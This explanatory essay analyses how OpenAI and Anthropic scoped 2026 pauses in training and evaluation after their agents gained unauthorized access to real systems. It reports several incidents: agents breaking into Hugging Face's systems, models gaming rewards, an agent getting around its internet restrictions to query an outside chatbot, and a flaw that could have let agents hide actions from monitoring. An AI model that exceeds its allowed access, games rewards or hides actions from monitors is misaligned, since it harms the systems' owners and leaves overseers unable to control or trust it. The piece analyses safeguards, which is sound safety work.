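In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during evaluations. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment". Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) used the phrase "deployment-focused" for the two-week pause, but OpenAI's announcement does not contain that phrase.

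While that pause singled out an algorithm within a certain group of models, the same announcement describes another that depended on the setting in which models ran. Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then restored this work case by case.

Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it had paused "higher-risk RL environments" for unreleased models for several weeks, as well as some cybersecurity evaluations. Most of the training had resumed by then, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor. The scope of the training pause depended on both the algorithm and a judgment about each environment.

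According to Fortune (2026), both companies pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one OpenAI training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. Anthropic thinks a disproportionate share of misbehavior, though not all of it, comes from environments that reward cheating or that cannot be solved without it.

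Training in such an environment can quickly make cheating common. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts at a hard task, cheating passes the test half the time, and honest attempts pass 2% of the time. About 20% of the passing attempts are then cheats. If developers train the model to copy the passing attempts, and it then cheats in about 20% of its attempts, cheats make up about 86% of the passes in the next round. If honest success is impossible, every pass is a cheat from the start. This method is repeated filtered imitation, which uses a supervised learning loss, so a pause that applied only to algorithms called reinforcement learning could leave the problem in place.

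Anthropic had already used narrower measures than a pause. In February, it discarded three days of training on one model after noticing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. By spring, it was producing new environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged over 10% of those environments for faults, including rewards that models could exploit and tasks that didn't work, and brought them back only after repairs. If faulty rewards are the problem, checking each environment addresses it more directly than stopping all reinforcement learning.

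None of this would have stopped the July incidents while they were happening, because they occurred during evaluations, when a model acts without receiving updates. A pause in reinforcement learning can prevent training from strengthening bad behavior in the next model, but a finished model can still act on what it has learned.

### From September onwards

On September 20, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. Rediff's *OpenAI halts training of top AI models after agent bypasses curbs* quotes the company as saying it then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The words "with tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference, which means running a trained model. On either reading,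 the pause covered activities that don't change a model's parameters, so the setting in which a model ran largely determined what was paused.

OpenAI also stated that the reward signal had penalized this behavior correctly. A correct penalty makes an action rarer in later episodes, but it can't prevent the action it penalizes from happening in the first place. If an agent tries something forbidden once in ten thousand episodes, it will try it about a hundred times in a million episodes.

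The table applies the three boundaries to different activities, ignoring each company's other restrictions. The last column uses the narrower reading of OpenAI's words.

| Activity | Pause on reinforcement learning | Pause on higher-risk environments | Pause on tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding single answers to math problems | Stops | Probably continues | Continues |
| Rewarding long tasks that use tools | Stops | Stops if the company rates them high-risk | Stops |
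| Copying an agent's successful episodes, repeatedly | Depends on the company's definition | Depends on the company's definition | Stops while the agent collects episodes with tools |
| Testing a finished model's hacking skills | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Running a base model in a ReAct loop | Continues | Continues | Stops |

OpenAI "resumed reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to a passage quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced this on October 23, along with a decision to keep its most advanced models off the internet during training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that agents can still use browsers and write code, but they work with a stored copy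 of the web.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) keeps that policy. The company now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools and requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. It relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave, and more on the model's own behavior after release.

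A boundary by setting depends on enforcement. In the September incident, the run failed to stop automatically, and staff shut it down about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its training environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, found further flaws in a separate review, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One flaw could have allowed agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified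 this.

Isolation also does not address what a model learns while it is isolated. If an agent learns on stored web pages that cheating is rewarded, it may cheat on the live web after release. A restriction on tools would also not cover rewards for single answers to hard problems, one of the main worries in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*. For these risks, a boundary based on rewards is more useful.

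Any partial pause also frees resources for other work. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the models' share of the company's computing hardware fell by about 59% in the following week, while the allocation to other classes of model rose by about 17%, which offset most of the decline.
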